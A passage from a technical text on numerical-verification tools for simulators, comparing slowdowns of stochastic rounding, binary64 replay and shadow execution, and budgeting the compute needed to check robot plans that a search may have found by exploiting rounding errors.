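|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| binary64 | CPU simulator in binary32 | 1 to 2 | 2 times | 1 | estimate |
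| binary64 | GPU arithmetic | 2 (data centre) to 64 (consumer) | 2 times | 1 | NVIDIA specifications |
| CADNA | sum of 1 million numbers | 52 | 3 times | 1 | Denis and colleagues, 2015 |
| CADNA | range of benchmarks | 10 to 100 | 3 times | 1 | Chen, 2026, citing earlier tests |
| Verrou | 72 code_aster tests | 2 | unchanged | 59 | Févotte and Lathuilière, 2019 |
| Verrou | neural networks | 10 to 1,000 | unchanged | 59 | Gonzalez-Pepe and colleagues, 2026 |
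| Verificarlo | binary32 sum of 100 million numbers | 6 | unchanged | 59 | De Oliveira Castro, 2024 |
| Verificarlo | binary64 equation solver | 160 | unchanged | 59 | De Oliveira Castro, 2024 |
| Verificarlo | ABINIT | 400 | unchanged | 59 | Chatelain and colleagues, undated |
| noisefloat | determinant of an 11 × 11 matrix | 128 (PyTorch), 1,124 (NumPy) | 3 times | 1 | Chen, 2026 |
| MPFR for every operation | sum of 1 million numbers | 116 | unchanged | 1 | Denis and colleagues, 2015 |
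| Error-free transformations | additions | about 10 | 2 times | 1 | estimate |
| Shadow execution with MPFR | several tools | 100 or more | 17 times at 1,000 bits | 1 | He and Panchekha, 2026 |

The 59 runs are the number needed to rule out a flip rate of 0.05 or more with 95 per cent confidence.

The figure of 116 for MPFR comes from an early version of Verificarlo that calculated its noisy operations with MPFR and then rounded them back to the original format. It is only a rough guide to a full re-run at higher precision, which would also need more memory. The tenfold slowdown for error-free transformations follows from the operation count, since an addition with its residue takes eight operations instead of one, and the tool also spends some time on bookkeeping.

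Noisefloat's two slowdown factors depend heavily on how fast the original code was. Without noisefloat, the PyTorch version of the determinant took 7.8 ms, 42 times as long as the NumPy version. With noisefloat, PyTorch took 1.0 s and NumPy 0.21 s, so NumPy was still faster despite its larger slowdown.

The slowdown multiplied by the number of runs matters more than the slowdown of a single run. Fifty-nine runs that each take 6 times the normal duration last as long as 354 ordinary rollouts, and at 160 times the normal duration they last as long as 9,440. One shadow execution at 100 times the normal duration is quicker than either, but it follows only the branches taken by the nominal run.

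Separate runs are easy to spread over many processors. In the test by Denis and colleagues, 128 runs took 835 s on one core and 54 s on 16 cores. But Verrou executes the threads within each run one at a time, so it slows a multithreaded simulator even more.

Memory is unlikely to be a problem for a robot with a few thousand state variables, but it can be for a large network or a long shadow execution. He and Panchekha left out 6 of 175 mostly small programs because the MPFR calculation ran out of memory on a machine with 32 GB.

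### A budget for 1,000 plans

If a rollout takes 10 s on one processor core and random rounding makes it ten times slower, testing one plan 59 times takes 5,900 s, or about 1.6 hours. Testing a thousand plans would take about 1,640 hours, and testing only the ten best would take about 16 hours. With Verificarlo's 160-fold slowdown, a single plan would take about 26 hours, so timing one run before planning the rest is worthwhile.

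If a rollout takes 10 s and replaying it in binary64 takes twice as long, each replay takes 20 s and 1,000 replays take 5.6 hours. On a consumer GPU, the replay could be up to 64 times slower than the original, so 1,000 replays could take 178 hours. A CPU may then be the better choice.

The checks below run from cheap to expensive. The last column gives the main thing that remains untested if the tester stops there.

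| Check | 1,000 plans | Ten finalists | Still untested after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the run unchanged | 2.8 h | 2 min | all effects of rounding, if the simulator is deterministic |
| Round everything up, then everything down | 5.6 h | 3 min | errors that cancel when all roundings go the same way |
| Replay in binary64 | 5.6 h | 3 min | errors that also occur in binary64 |
| One run with stochastic rounding | 28 h | 17 min | plans that fail under only some roundings |
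| Shadow execution at 100 times | 278 h | 2.8 h | where the other side of a reversed branch leads |
| 59 runs with stochastic rounding | 1,639 h | 16 h | flip rates below about 0.05 |

Running the first four checks on every plan and the last two on ten finalists takes about 61 hours. The single stochastic run is especially effective for the time it takes, because plans that exploit the stopped clock flip almost every time and the run catches nearly all of them. But a plan with a flip rate of 0.1 has a 90 per cent chance of passing the run.

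If the tester wants to limit the overall risk of passing a fragile plan among ten finalists, correcting for multiple plans raises the number of runs per plan from 59 to 103 and the time from 16 hours to 29. Plans that fail take less time if the tester accepts only plans with no flips, because testing can stop at the first flip.

A failure in an early check should prompt a closer look rather than automatic rejection. Rounding everything up makes the sound 60-second plan miss its deadline, and a single binary64 replay of a chaotic task may fail by chance. Chaotic tasks therefore need enough compute for runs from many starting states.

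### When the search has already favoured rounding errors

Testing only the finalists is much quicker, but it assumes that some of them are sound. In the earlier invented example, a search through a million candidates returned about thirty spurious successes and one sound plan. If the tester picks ten of those 31 at random, there is a 68 per cent chance of missing the sound plan. The tests might then reject all ten within minutes and leave the tester with no plan to use. Ranking by score could make this worse, since a spurious plan that never runs out of time can be slow and careful, and so may outscore the sound one. Replaying all 31 successes in binary64 before choosing finalists would take about ten minutes.

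Checking plans only after the search is too late if the search builds new plans from earlier successes, because it may never produce a sound plan. The tester therefore needs to check some plans during the search. If each generation has 1,000 candidates, replaying the best ten in binary64 adds only 2 per cent to the computing time.

If many of those ten plans fail for the same reason, the tester should stop the search and repair the simulator. Deleting the failed plans would leave the fault in place and steer the search toward plans that exploit it but still pass the binary64 replay.
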